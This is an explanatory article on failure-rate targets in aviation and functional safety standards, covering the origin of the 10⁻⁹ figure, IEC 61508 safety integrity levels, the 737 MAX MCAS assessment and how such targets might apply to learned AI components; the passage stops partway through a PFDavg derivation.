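# Quantitative failure-rate targets in aviation, automotive and functional safety standards, and whether they can apply to learned AI components

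## What is a failure-rate target, and what kinds of failure does it cover?

A failure-rate target is an upper limit on how often a piece of equipment may fail in a dangerous way, for example once in ten million hours of operation. Engineers in several industries work to such limits, and regulators or independent certifiers want evidence that a design meets them before it goes into service. Each target applies to a particular failure with particular effects, such as the loss of all braking or a valve that stays open when it should close. An airliner therefore has many targets, but none for the loss of in-flight entertainment, because that failure is not dangerous.

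The best-known targets come from three families of standards. In civil aviation, the US rule 25.1309 and its European counterpart limit the probability of failures that endanger a large aeroplane, and companion documents such as DO-178C cover the aeroplane's software. IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998, covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems across industry and sorts their safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508's approach to road vehicles and uses its own grades, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs).

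### Hours, demands and the constant-rate model

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by some amount of use. For equipment that runs continuously, such as an engine controller, the natural measure of use is hours. An emergency shutdown valve sits idle for months but must close when needed, so engineers state its target as a probability of failure per demand. IEC 61508 uses the per-demand measure (PFDavg) for functions that face less than one demand a year on average and the per-hour measure (PFH) for the rest, according to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a compendium for engineering students in Norway.

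Lundteigen's worked example shows how the two units are related. A safety function with a probability of failure on demand of 0.005 may fail once in 200 demands. If the dangerous situation arises about once a year, the function fails to stop it about once in 200 years. If the situation starts to arise twice a year, the function fails to stop it about once in 100 years, even though its probability of failure on demand hasn't changed.

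Aviation's version of the hourly unit is the average probability per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines it as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the whole life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by the total hours they are expected to fly. (A failure condition is an aircraft-level state with safety effects; other industries call this a hazard.) In practice, analysts take the probability on a flight of average length and divide it by that length in hours. This would make a failure that matters only during landing look ten times safer on a ten-hour flight than on a one-hour flight, even though the risk per flight is the same. For such failures, the FAA has applicants divide the probability per flight by one hour, regardless of the flight's length.

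To get from a rate to a probability, one has to assume something about how the rate behaves over time. The usual assumption is that it stays constant: a component that is still working is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in its first. Write λ for the rate per hour. The chance of surviving one very short interval is 1 minus λ times the length of the interval, and multiplying these chances together over t hours gives

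P(failure by time t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

When λt is small, the right-hand side is very nearly λt, so people usually just multiply the rate by the time. Suppose a component has a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours. Over a ten-hour flight, the product is 0.0001 and the exact formula gives 0.000099995, which is practically the same. Over a year of continuous running (8,760 hours), the product is 0.0876 and the exact figure is 0.0839, so multiplying slightly overstates the risk.

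The same component has a mean time to failure of 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years, but a typical one might wear out after five, because the constant rate describes only the middle of a component's life. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, describes how the failure rate starts high, while weak specimens fail, then stays flat for a long time and rises as wear sets in. This pattern is called the "bathtub curve". Manufacturers can remove many early failures by running components for a while before delivery, and owners can avoid the final rise by replacing them in time. However, several of the standards that Schäbe compares don't cover ageing, and the constant rate then depends on an unstated assumption that owners replace parts before they wear out.

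### Why a worse outcome must be rarer

Engineers commonly express risk as frequency multiplied by consequence. A failure that could kill a hundred people must therefore be far rarer than one that could bruise a single passenger for the two to be equally tolerable. Neither failure's rate can be reduced to zero. Lundteigen quotes the international electrotechnical vocabulary, which defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", so somebody has to decide what level of risk is unacceptable.

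The International Federation of Airworthiness uses the term proportionality for the principle that more severe failures must be rarer. To turn this into a scale, it first sets an objective for the most severe outcome. Failures of no consequence need no limit, and the classes in between get intermediate ones. In the FAA's scale, a minor failure condition, such as one that slightly adds to the crew's workload, may be "probable", which means that it is expected at least once in the life of each aeroplane. Major and hazardous conditions must be progressively rarer. A catastrophic condition, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", which means that it is not expected to occur in the entire life of all aeroplanes of that type. The corresponding probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour.

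The severity scale is coarser than the multiplication suggests. The FAA counts two deaths as multiple fatalities, so a failure condition that would kill two people and one that would kill four hundred are in the same class and have the same limit. The classes are a matter of judgement, and only the probabilities can be calculated.

### Random and systematic failures

The arithmetic above assumes that a part breaks. Many dangerous failures happen when no part has broken, and IEC 61508 puts these in a separate category. Ladkin (2018) reproduces the two definitions in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation and occurs at a random time. Ladkin warns that "random" here has little to do with its meaning in statistics: "It means that your kit breaks." A systematic failure follows deterministically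 from some cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. Any failure that is not a random hardware failure counts as systematic.

A relay whose contacts corrode is a simple example of random hardware failure. One relay may last nine years and another from the same batch twenty, because of small manufacturing differences and because different decay processes act on them at different speeds. Nobody can predict which relay will fail next, but an operator with ten thousand of them can divide each year's failures by the hours of operation and expect roughly the same rate the next year. Replacing the failed relay with a new one fixes the problem.

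*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives an example of a systematic failure. A program adds one to a counter each time it runs, and the counter can hold numbers up to 65,535. On the 65,536th run, the counter wraps round to zero and the program produces a wrong output. A tester who watched only the first 65,535 runs would have seen no failure and might have estimated a failure rate close to zero, even though the next run was certain to fail. Replacing the computer does not help, because the same program will fail at the same count. A backup computer that started the same program at the same moment will fail at the same time as the first.

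According to the notes to the IEC definitions, engineers can quantify the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but they cannot do so for systematic failures because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them.

Hardware can also fail systematically. Schäbe gives the example of a mechanical part designed too weak for its load. It fails from fatigue at an unpredictable time and looks just like a worn-out component, but the cause is a design mistake. Industries also differ in how they separate random from systematic failures. A definition in the *Random Failure* entry of the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry reference, counts slips by tired or inattentive operators as random failures, while IEC 61508 restricts the term to hardware.

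In the functional safety standards, the calculated figure covers only random hardware failures. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments, explains that under both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, hardware has to meet quantitative metrics, while manufacturers manage systematic failures through a rigorous development process and leave them out of the metrics. Aviation is similar in practice. The FAA's definition of a failure condition includes those caused by errors in requirements, design or implementation, so in principle the numerical limit applies whatever the cause. For complex systems, however, the FAA accepts "development assurance" against such errors, meaning planned and systematic work to find and correct them. The calculation that an applicant uses to show compliance therefore includes failures of parts but not development errors.

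### How a fixed program can fail at random

A program can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out or develop new bugs after delivery. Butler and Finelli explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center. The program may be fixed, but its inputs arrive in an order that nobody controls. If each input has probability p of triggering a fault and K inputs arrive each hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). For small p, this is almost exactly 1 − exp(−Kpt), which is the relay's formula with Kp as the rate.

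A control program that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours. For its probability of failure over those ten hours to be no more than one in a billion, p, its probability of failure on each input, can be no more than about 2.8 in a million billion.

Ladkin's chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (2017) illustrates the same idea with an urn of balls. Each ball is marked with an input, and is white if the program handles that input correctly and black if it does not. The more common an input is, the more balls carry it. The colours never change because the program is fixed. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs. Black balls turn up unpredictably but in a steady proportion over a long series, and all the randomness comes from the drawing. The same program has a different failure probability in a place with a different mix of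 inputs, because the urn then holds a different mix of balls.

Daniels and Tudor think that this picture misleads more often than it helps. It requires the probability of failure to be the same on every run, and they argue that this is seldom true of real programs. Their counterexamples include the counter and a program that cannot handle 29 February. If that program were started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

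Their critics replied in the same journal. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, argued that the counterexamples break the method's rules. Each trial must start from the same internal state, which resetting the memory ensures, but a counter that keeps running changes that state between trials. If the date affects the result, it is also an input, and four years without a leap day do not represent the dates on which the program will run. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year case a textbook mistake. They point to nuclear reactor protection systems, where demands may come a year apart and one outcome can hardly influence the next. The software-based primary protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and statistical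 testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this target.

The replies successfully defend the mathematics, and Daniels and Tudor themselves allow that the constant probability may hold for a simple interlock with no memory. But their more practical worry still stands. Testers can't sample a program's inputs properly without knowing what they are, and Daniels and Tudor note how hard it is to list everything in its surroundings that a program depends on. Someone who forgot about leap years when writing the program may well forget about them again when planning the test. A failure rate for software can therefore be meaningful but very hard to determine. The critics Littlewood and Strigini also concede that nobody can demonstrate in advance the rates required of the most critical aircraft systems.

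### Learned components and their operating conditions

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, typically a neural network, such as one that finds pedestrians in camera images. Engineers choose the network's structure and training images, and a training procedure then adjusts a very large number of internal values until the outputs are right for most of those images. If the values stay fixed afterwards, the network is a fixed program, and its mistakes are systematic failures by IEC 61508's definitions. But there is no faulty line of code to correct. The images that the network gets wrong are scattered among those it gets right. Developers expect some errors to remain, and they routinely measure the error rate on images kept out of the training. An error rate of some sort is therefore often available early for a learned component, whereas people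 dispute the error rates of ordinary software.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions in which a system is designed to work. For an automated taxi, it might be certain streets of one city, in daylight or darkness, below a given speed and never in snow. Ladkin illustrates why such conditions matter with a company that tests its coins for fairness indoors, in summer and during office hours, and a customer who wants to toss them on winter evenings in a windy beer garden. The test results carry over only if nothing that differs between the two settings affects the toss. Statisticians would also want the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs. An ODD need not include this information. Two taxi fleets could run the same network within the same ODD, and the one that works mostly at night in the rain could have a much higher failure rate.

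## Where does aviation's one-in-a-billion figure come from, and what does it require?

The limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per flight hour) dates from the development of Concorde in the 1960s. Before then, airworthiness rules mostly told designers what to build. *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) quotes an early rule, "Chain sprockets shall be guarded". Such rules worked while each system was simple and self-contained. The automatic landing systems of the early 1960s had many more connections and dependencies, and nobody could tell by looking at them that they were safe. Authorities therefore began to state the level of safety they expected, and left designers to show by analysis and tests that a system reached it.

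### From accident records to 10⁻⁹

The FAA explains the derivation of the one-in-a-billion figure in an appendix to its system safety guidance, AC 25.1309-1B. For Concorde, British regulators wanted the probability of a severe accident caused by aircraft systems to be lower than the existing rate. They put the overall rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that systems caused 10% of them, or one per ten million hours.

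At first this limit applied to all catastrophic failure conditions added together. Guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities, the European body that preceded today's EU regulator, explains the difficulty: nobody could say whether an aeroplane met the limit until analysts had put numbers on every one of its systems. The British regulators got round this by assuming that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and giving each an equal share:

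10⁻⁶ (severe accidents per hour) × 0.1 (share due to systems) ÷ 100 (failure conditions) = 10⁻⁹

None of the three inputs is precise. The European guidance states that the figure of a hundred was assumed "arbitrarily". Vincent also starts from a different accident rate, about four per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per ten million hours, and in his account the authorities chose one per ten million to make new aircraft safer than old ones. The same target therefore maintains the existing safety level in one account but is a fourfold improvement in the other. It is best read as a round number of about the right size.

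Because of the division by a hundred, the rule still limits each failure condition separately and sets no limit on the total. An airliner with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, would comply, but its total would be three times what the British regulators had in mind.

The FAA adopted the British numbers in 1982 to make sure that the growing number of safety-critical systems didn't make catastrophic accidents more likely, and it has kept them since. Section 25.1309 requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", which the regulations define only in words ("not anticipated to occur"). The 10⁻⁹ figure appears only in the guidance, which has no legal force, and applicants may propose other ways of showing that they comply.

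### The severity scale

The guidance sorts failure conditions into five classes:

| Class | Effect on the aeroplane | Effect on passengers and cabin crew | Effect on the flight crew | Permitted probability | Average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | None | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of capability or safety margin | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
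| Major | Significant loss of capability or safety margin | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or significantly more work | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of capability or safety margin | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | Distress or a workload that makes their performance unreliable | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Multiple deaths | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

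"About" has a defined meaning here. The FAA may accept a calculated result up to twice the limit for a major failure condition and three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. A catastrophic failure condition could therefore pass at 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the FAA may allow a larger factor in individual cases. Its stated reason is that data on component failure rates are rarely precise enough for accurate estimates.

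The amount of proof required also rises with severity. Applicants need no calculation for a minor failure condition. For a major one, a good service record with similar equipment is usually enough. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, applicants generally need a detailed analysis that combines engineering judgement with calculation.

Engineers assign the class in a functional hazard assessment early in the design. For each function of the aeroplane, such as displaying airspeed, they work out what would happen if it stopped or went wrong. Later work depends on this classification, because the limit is ten thousand times stricter for a catastrophic failure than for a major one.

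### Redundancy and shared causes

A catastrophic failure condition must also not result from any single failure, so a manufacturer can't comply by relying on one part, even if that part's failure rate is far below 10⁻⁹. The rule has a narrow exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude that they would not happen. The FAA does not allow applicants to use probabilities to argue for this exception.

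Designers therefore need redundancy, which makes such low failure rates possible. Suppose either of two channels can perform a function alone, and losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, independently of the other, and both work at the start of a five-hour flight.

- The chance that one particular channel fails during the flight is 10⁻⁵ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵.
- The chance that both fail is (5 × 10⁻⁵)² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.
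- The average probability per flight hour is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 5 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Two fairly ordinary channels thus achieve half the permitted rate.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures are common-cause failures, in which a single event, such as a fluid leak or a voltage surge, disables both channels. The two channels then fail together at 1% of 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit. Adding a third channel would reduce the contribution from independent failures to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per flight hour, but if the shared cause disables that channel too, the 10⁻⁷ would remain.

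The two-channel design could meet the limit only if shared causes accounted for no more than about one in 20,000 failures. Nobody can measure a fraction that small for a new design, because a channel with this failure rate would need two billion hours of operation to produce 20,000 failures.

Applicants instead look for shared causes by studying the design, and the FAA's guidance describes three ways to do this. In a zonal safety analysis, engineers examine each area of the aeroplane for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. In a particular risk analysis, they trace the effects of outside events such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or a fire. In a common mode analysis, they look for errors in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several parts which the calculation treats as independent. Software errors also belong in this last group, and DO-178C deals with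 them without a failure rate. The 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the example depends on the quality of these studies, although they don't appear in the arithmetic.

The FAA also counts any set of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent. A design whose failures share a cause can therefore violate the single-failure rule as well as the numerical limit.

A poor design can meet the numerical target. The guidance puts the probability of a cargo compartment fire at 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. If an uncontrolled fire would destroy the aeroplane, even a fire protection system that failed in one fire out of 35 would bring the combined probability down to 10⁻⁹. The FAA therefore asks that any single failure that disables the protection meet at least the criteria for a major failure condition.

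### Failures that nobody notices

The two-channel calculation assumed that both channels worked at take-off. That assumption doesn't hold if one of them can break without anybody noticing, which the FAA calls a latent failure. Suppose the second channel is a standby unit that mechanics check every 1,000 flight hours. The chance that it has already failed rises to 1% just before a check and averages about 0.5% over the interval. The main channel still fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the average probability of losing both is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is fifty times the limit even though the parts are the same.

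More frequent checks would lower the average risk, but an average can meet the limit while some flights carry a much higher risk. One of the FAA's examples pairs a latent failure, which has a probability of 0.004 by the time of the next check, with an active failure that has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on each flight. The product is 10⁻⁹, which is acceptable. But just before the check, one aeroplane in 250 is flying with the latent failure, and on those aeroplanes the active failure alone would be catastrophic.

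Until recently, US rules did not prevent the FAA from certifying such a design. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that took effect on 26 September 2024, changed this after accidents and incidents in which hidden failures had played a part. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical and minimise the duration of any that remain. The rule is stricter still where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The applicant must then show that:

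- further fault tolerance is impractical;
- once any one latent failure has happened, the remaining probability of catastrophe is remote, or about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour;
- the latent failures that could combine with any given active failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

The design in the FAA's example fails the last condition, because 0.004 is more than 0.001. The 10⁻⁹ limit still applies to the combination, so if the hidden failure has a probability of 0.001, the active failure can occur at a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁶ per hour.

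Europe adopted consistent criteria for latent failures in January 2020. The FAA at first proposed a broader version that would have applied the 1-in-1,000 limit to every significant latent failure unless the applicant proved that meeting it was impractical. Manufacturers and foreign regulators asked for closer agreement with the European rule, and the FAA moved the broader limit into its guidance as one way to comply.

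### Disputes over the calculation

Appendix F of the guidance defines the quantity that applicants compare with the limits. Applicants first work out the length and phases of an average flight, then calculate the probability of the failure condition on each flight. They average those probabilities over all the flights in the relevant period and divide the result by the average flight's length in hours.

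MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, an article on a mathematics website, argues that the FAA introduced an error into the averaging step. Its author says he helped write the latest edition of ARP 4761, an industry guide to safety assessment. The FAA's 2022 draft for comment added up the probabilities for all N flights and divided by N. The final version does this only for parts checked before each flight. For parts whose condition is unknown at the start of a flight, it divides the probability for one unspecified flight by N.

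With 200 five-hour flights between checks, the probability that the standby unit has failed rises from 0.00005 on the first flight to 0.01 on the last, averaging about 0.005. Someone who put the last flight's value into the new formula would divide 0.01 by 200 and get 0.00005, which is a hundred times too low. That figure is the chance that the unit breaks on any given flight, but the danger depends on how many flights the aeroplane makes with the unit already broken.

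The criticism is correct that the formula lacks a necessary sum, but the error probably has less practical effect than the article suggests. The text just above the formula still includes the instruction to add up the probabilities for each flight and divide by the number of flights. MathPages also points out that applicants may propose the European version of the calculation, which has the correct formula.

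Another disagreement concerns the FAA's practice of dividing the probability of failure per flight by one hour, instead of the flight's length, when a failure matters only in one phase of flight. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* describes a system that can fail dangerously only in the first half hour, at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which gives a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight. On an aeroplane that makes ten-hour flights, dividing by the flight's length gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the requirement, but the FAA's method gives 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit.

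MathPages defends dividing by the full length of the flight. It says the limit was meant to keep the chance of catastrophe from any one system failure below 1 in 100 over ten million flight hours, and that a long-haul aeroplane takes off less often in those hours. The FAA does not want averaging over a long, uneventful cruise to hide a risk concentrated in a short part of the flight. The dispute is about whether aeroplanes should be equally safe per hour or per flight, which calculation cannot settle.

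### Why 10⁻⁹ is not an accident rate

A successful airliner type might have 5,000 aeroplanes that each fly 90,000 hours, for a fleet total of 4.5 × 10⁸ flight hours. A failure condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would be expected to occur 0.45 times in those hours, with a 36% chance of occurring at least once. This is a generous reading of "not anticipated to occur". With the tolerance factor of three, the expected number of occurrences rises to 1.35.

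If the type had a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic accidents would be 45. This is the original budget of one per ten million hours, applied to a very large fleet. A real type would have fewer if most of its failure conditions were well below the limit, but the numbers don't guarantee that.

The FAA says the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They apply only to causes it calls "statistically controllable", and they help an analyst judge whether a design has enough redundancy. Meeting them is some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. If experience indicates that a failure condition can occur, it does not count as extremely improbable, even if its calculated probability is 10⁻⁹. The FAA wants the calculation to supplement engineering judgement, partly because the result is so sensitive to assumptions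 about independence and failure rates.

Actual accident rates have fallen a long way since the 1960s. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024. If an average flight lasts two and a half hours, this is roughly one per fifteen million flight hours from all causes. The British regulators had allowed one "severe" accident per ten million hours from system failures alone. The comparison is loose, since fatal and "severe" accidents are not quite the same and seven is a small number from a single year. Better training and air traffic control also account for some of the improvement.

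This record is compatible with the targets, but it can't confirm that any particular failure condition meets 10⁻⁹. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far longer than any test programme, and a given condition may never occur even in a large fleet. The FAA bases its case for keeping the numbers on the results of the whole approach, saying service experience has shown that fail-safe design, together with both kinds of guidance, achieves acceptable safety.

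### The Boeing 737 MAX

Each limit in the scale depends on the failure condition's severity class. Boeing based the class of one 737 MAX failure condition on assumptions about pilots that two crashes contradicted.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. As originally delivered, MCAS could act on a high reading from either one of the two angle-of-attack sensors. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

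The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing assessed MCAS. Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, correct it at once and, if it continued, follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. To check this, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, so the pilots did not get the other warnings that such a fault would produce.

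On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and eventually the crew no longer fully countered it. All 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had encountered the same fault, switched off the electric trim that MCAS used, and continued to their destination.

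On 10 March 2019, a similar fault struck Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Its crew also appear to have switched off the trim, but the aeroplane was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Judging by the flight data, the switches were later back on. MCAS then acted again, and the aeroplane crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The NTSB found that the crews of the three flights had each responded differently, and that none had responded as Boeing assumed.

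A major failure condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, or 4,500 times in the life of the fleet described above, and a single failure is allowed to cause it. If Boeing had classed unintended activation as catastrophic, the single-failure rule would have prohibited a version of MCAS that one bad sensor could set off.

Crew response is a weak point in the method. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error, so analysts may assume that the crew will carry out a reasonable action successfully if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. This in effect sets the probability of crew error to zero. But if a failure condition occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour and becomes catastrophic when the crew mishandle it, they must handle it correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000 to keep the rate of catastrophe at 10⁻⁹ per hour. Nobody had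 shown that pilots could do this while dealing with several alarms at once.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said that Boeing's and the FAA's assumptions about pilots did not match what these crews experienced. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, whose guidance had allowed such assumptions without clear direction on the effects of multiple alerts. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks applicants to verify that a warning will appear, that crews will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. Applicants must consult pilots and human-factors specialists where appropriate and consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all, but the guidance still does not assign a number to crew error.

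## How does IEC 61508 turn a risk into a safety integrity level?

Under IEC 61508, the company responsible for a plant works out how far it has to reduce each risk, and the standard converts that reduction into a SIL. The FAA sets a maximum probability for each class of failure condition, but IEC 61508 has no such list because it applies to chemical plants, railway signalling, factory machines and much else, and their hazards have little in common. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the standard's first part, neither sets a SIL for any safety function nor prescribes a method for choosing one.

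### From a hazard to a required risk reduction

The analysis first considers the plant without its safety systems. A team of designers, operators and maintenance staff goes through the drawings section by section, usually in a workshop called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They combine properties of the process, such as flow, pressure and temperature, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to describe possible deviations. For each deviation, they ask what could cause it and what it could lead to. "More pressure" in a tank might come from a blocked outlet and end in an explosion.

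The team then estimates how often each dangerous event would happen and compares this with the highest frequency the company will tolerate. The ratio of the two is the required risk reduction. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank would exceed the design limit once in 5 years, and the company tolerates this once in 10,000 years, so it needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000.

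A single safety function could provide the whole reduction if it failed no more than once in 2,000 demands. Or the company could combine a function that fails once in 100 demands with an independent relief valve that fails once in 20, since 100 × 20 = 2,000.

### The two SIL tables

IEC 61508 gives each SIL two bands, one for each measure of failure:

| SIL | PFDavg (less than one demand a year) | PFH (more frequent demands or continuous operation) |
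|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A function that is allowed to fail once in 2,000 demands has a PFDavg of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and needs SIL 3. One that is allowed to fail once in 100 demands is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen assigns it SIL 2, the stricter level. The relief valve gets no SIL because the standard doesn't cover purely mechanical equipment.

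An emergency shutdown belongs in the per-demand column and a machine's speed control in the hourly one. The two columns are equivalent at about one demand a year. If a function faces one demand a year and fails on one in 100, it lets through one dangerous event per 100 years. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so this is about one event per million hours, the corresponding boundary in the hourly column.

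The tables also prevent a single safety system from claiming fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per demand or 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, however good its design. IEC explains that these limits reflect what relatively complex systems can currently achieve, and that simple ones may do better. In aviation, 10⁻⁹ per hour is a target that several systems can meet together, not a limit on what one system can claim. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, but railway signalling relies on it because a railway has few other systems that could share the risk reduction.

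### A worked example: pressure in a tank

The draft of the standard's fifth part (IEC, 2025) describes several ways to choose a SIL. One is the risk graph, a flowchart that leads from a few judgements about the hazard to a SIL. Another is layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of each cause by the probability that all the layers of protection fail.

Lundteigen applies LOPA to a tank that separates gas from liquid and could explode if its pressure rose too high. The tank already has two protections: a safety function that closes the inlet valve when the pressure is high (the "pressure trip") and a mechanical relief valve. In her example, they leave a total frequency of one overpressure in 833 years. The individual figures below are invented for illustration, but they add up to her total:

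| Cause | Times per year | Control system fails to correct it | Pressure trip fails | Relief valve fails | Overpressures per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet valve closes by mistake | 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0010 |
| Surge from upstream | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| Total | | | | | 0.0012 |

The ordinary control system gets no credit in the first row because it operates the outlet valve and may have caused the problem. In the second row it can help, but the team may not assume that it fails less often than one time in ten, because a lower figure would treat it as if it had met the requirements for a safety function. Some analyses also have a column for circumstances that make harm less likely, such as a rescue team close by.

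The company tolerates one overpressure in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year, so it needs another layer that fails on at most 0.083 of demands (0.0001 ÷ 0.0012), which is in the SIL 1 band. Lundteigen adds a function that opens valves to release the gas to a flare, with a PFDavg of 0.05. This reduces the frequency to 0.00006 a year, or one overpressure in 16,667 years.

The required SIL is not very sensitive to the estimates. If the team had underestimated the total by a factor of eight, the new function would still need only SIL 1, although a PFDavg of 0.05 would no longer be low enough. This tolerance is useful because the frequencies often come from a company's standard list, based on expert judgement and operating experience.

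Errors about independence matter more. Suppose the pressure trip and the new function shared a pressure sensor that had a 0.005 chance of being broken when needed. Overpressure would then occur about once every 2,900 years, more than three times as often as the limit allows, even though each function on its own still had the failure probability the team had assumed.

### How much risk is tolerable?

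The limit of one in 10,000 years is a choice, and Lundteigen points out that any such threshold implies that some deaths are acceptable if they are rare.

In Britain, the modern approach grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. Layfield wanted the evaluation of risk to be based on public opinion, and HSE says this use of "tolerable" was new at the time.

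The resulting framework has three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable, whatever the benefits. A risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable, and nobody expects further reduction. In the middle region, a company may run a risk only if it has reduced that risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* suggests setting the upper limit at an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the lower limit at about 1 in a million for both.

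Under ALARP, a company has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose each overpressure of the tank would kill five people, and a further safety function would make overpressures ten times rarer. The function would prevent 0.000054 overpressures a year, or 0.0068 deaths over 25 years. If the company values preventing one death at £2 million, this benefit is worth about £13,500. A function that costs £20,000 is probably still required, because its cost is only about 1.5 times the benefit, but one that costs £1 million is not. A company whose risk is close to the upper limit has to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit than one whose risk is already low.

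HSE's limits apply to a person's total risk, while LOPA needs a limit for a single type of accident. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note that industry widely uses the HSE document, and criticise how companies apply such targets. One difficulty is that a worker faces many hazards, so each can have only part of the total. The offshore oil industry often allows the loss of a main safety feature, such as the escape routes, once in 10,000 years, and sets a limit ten times stricter for each event that could cause it. This allows for ten such events, much as aviation's division by a hundred allows for a hundred catastrophic failure conditions.

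### Calculating PFDavg and PFH

Once the company has assigned a SIL, its engineers must show that the equipment achieves it. For a single channel, which is one chain of equipment that can perform the function alone, the most important number is the rate of dangerous undetected failures. These correspond to aviation's latent failures. The equipment's automatic self-checks don't detect them, so they stay hidden until the next demand or manual "proof test".

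Write λ for this rate and T for the time between tests. As with the aeroplane's standby unit, the probability that the channel has already failed grows from almost zero after one test to about λT before the next, so its average is

PFDavg ≈ λT ÷ 2

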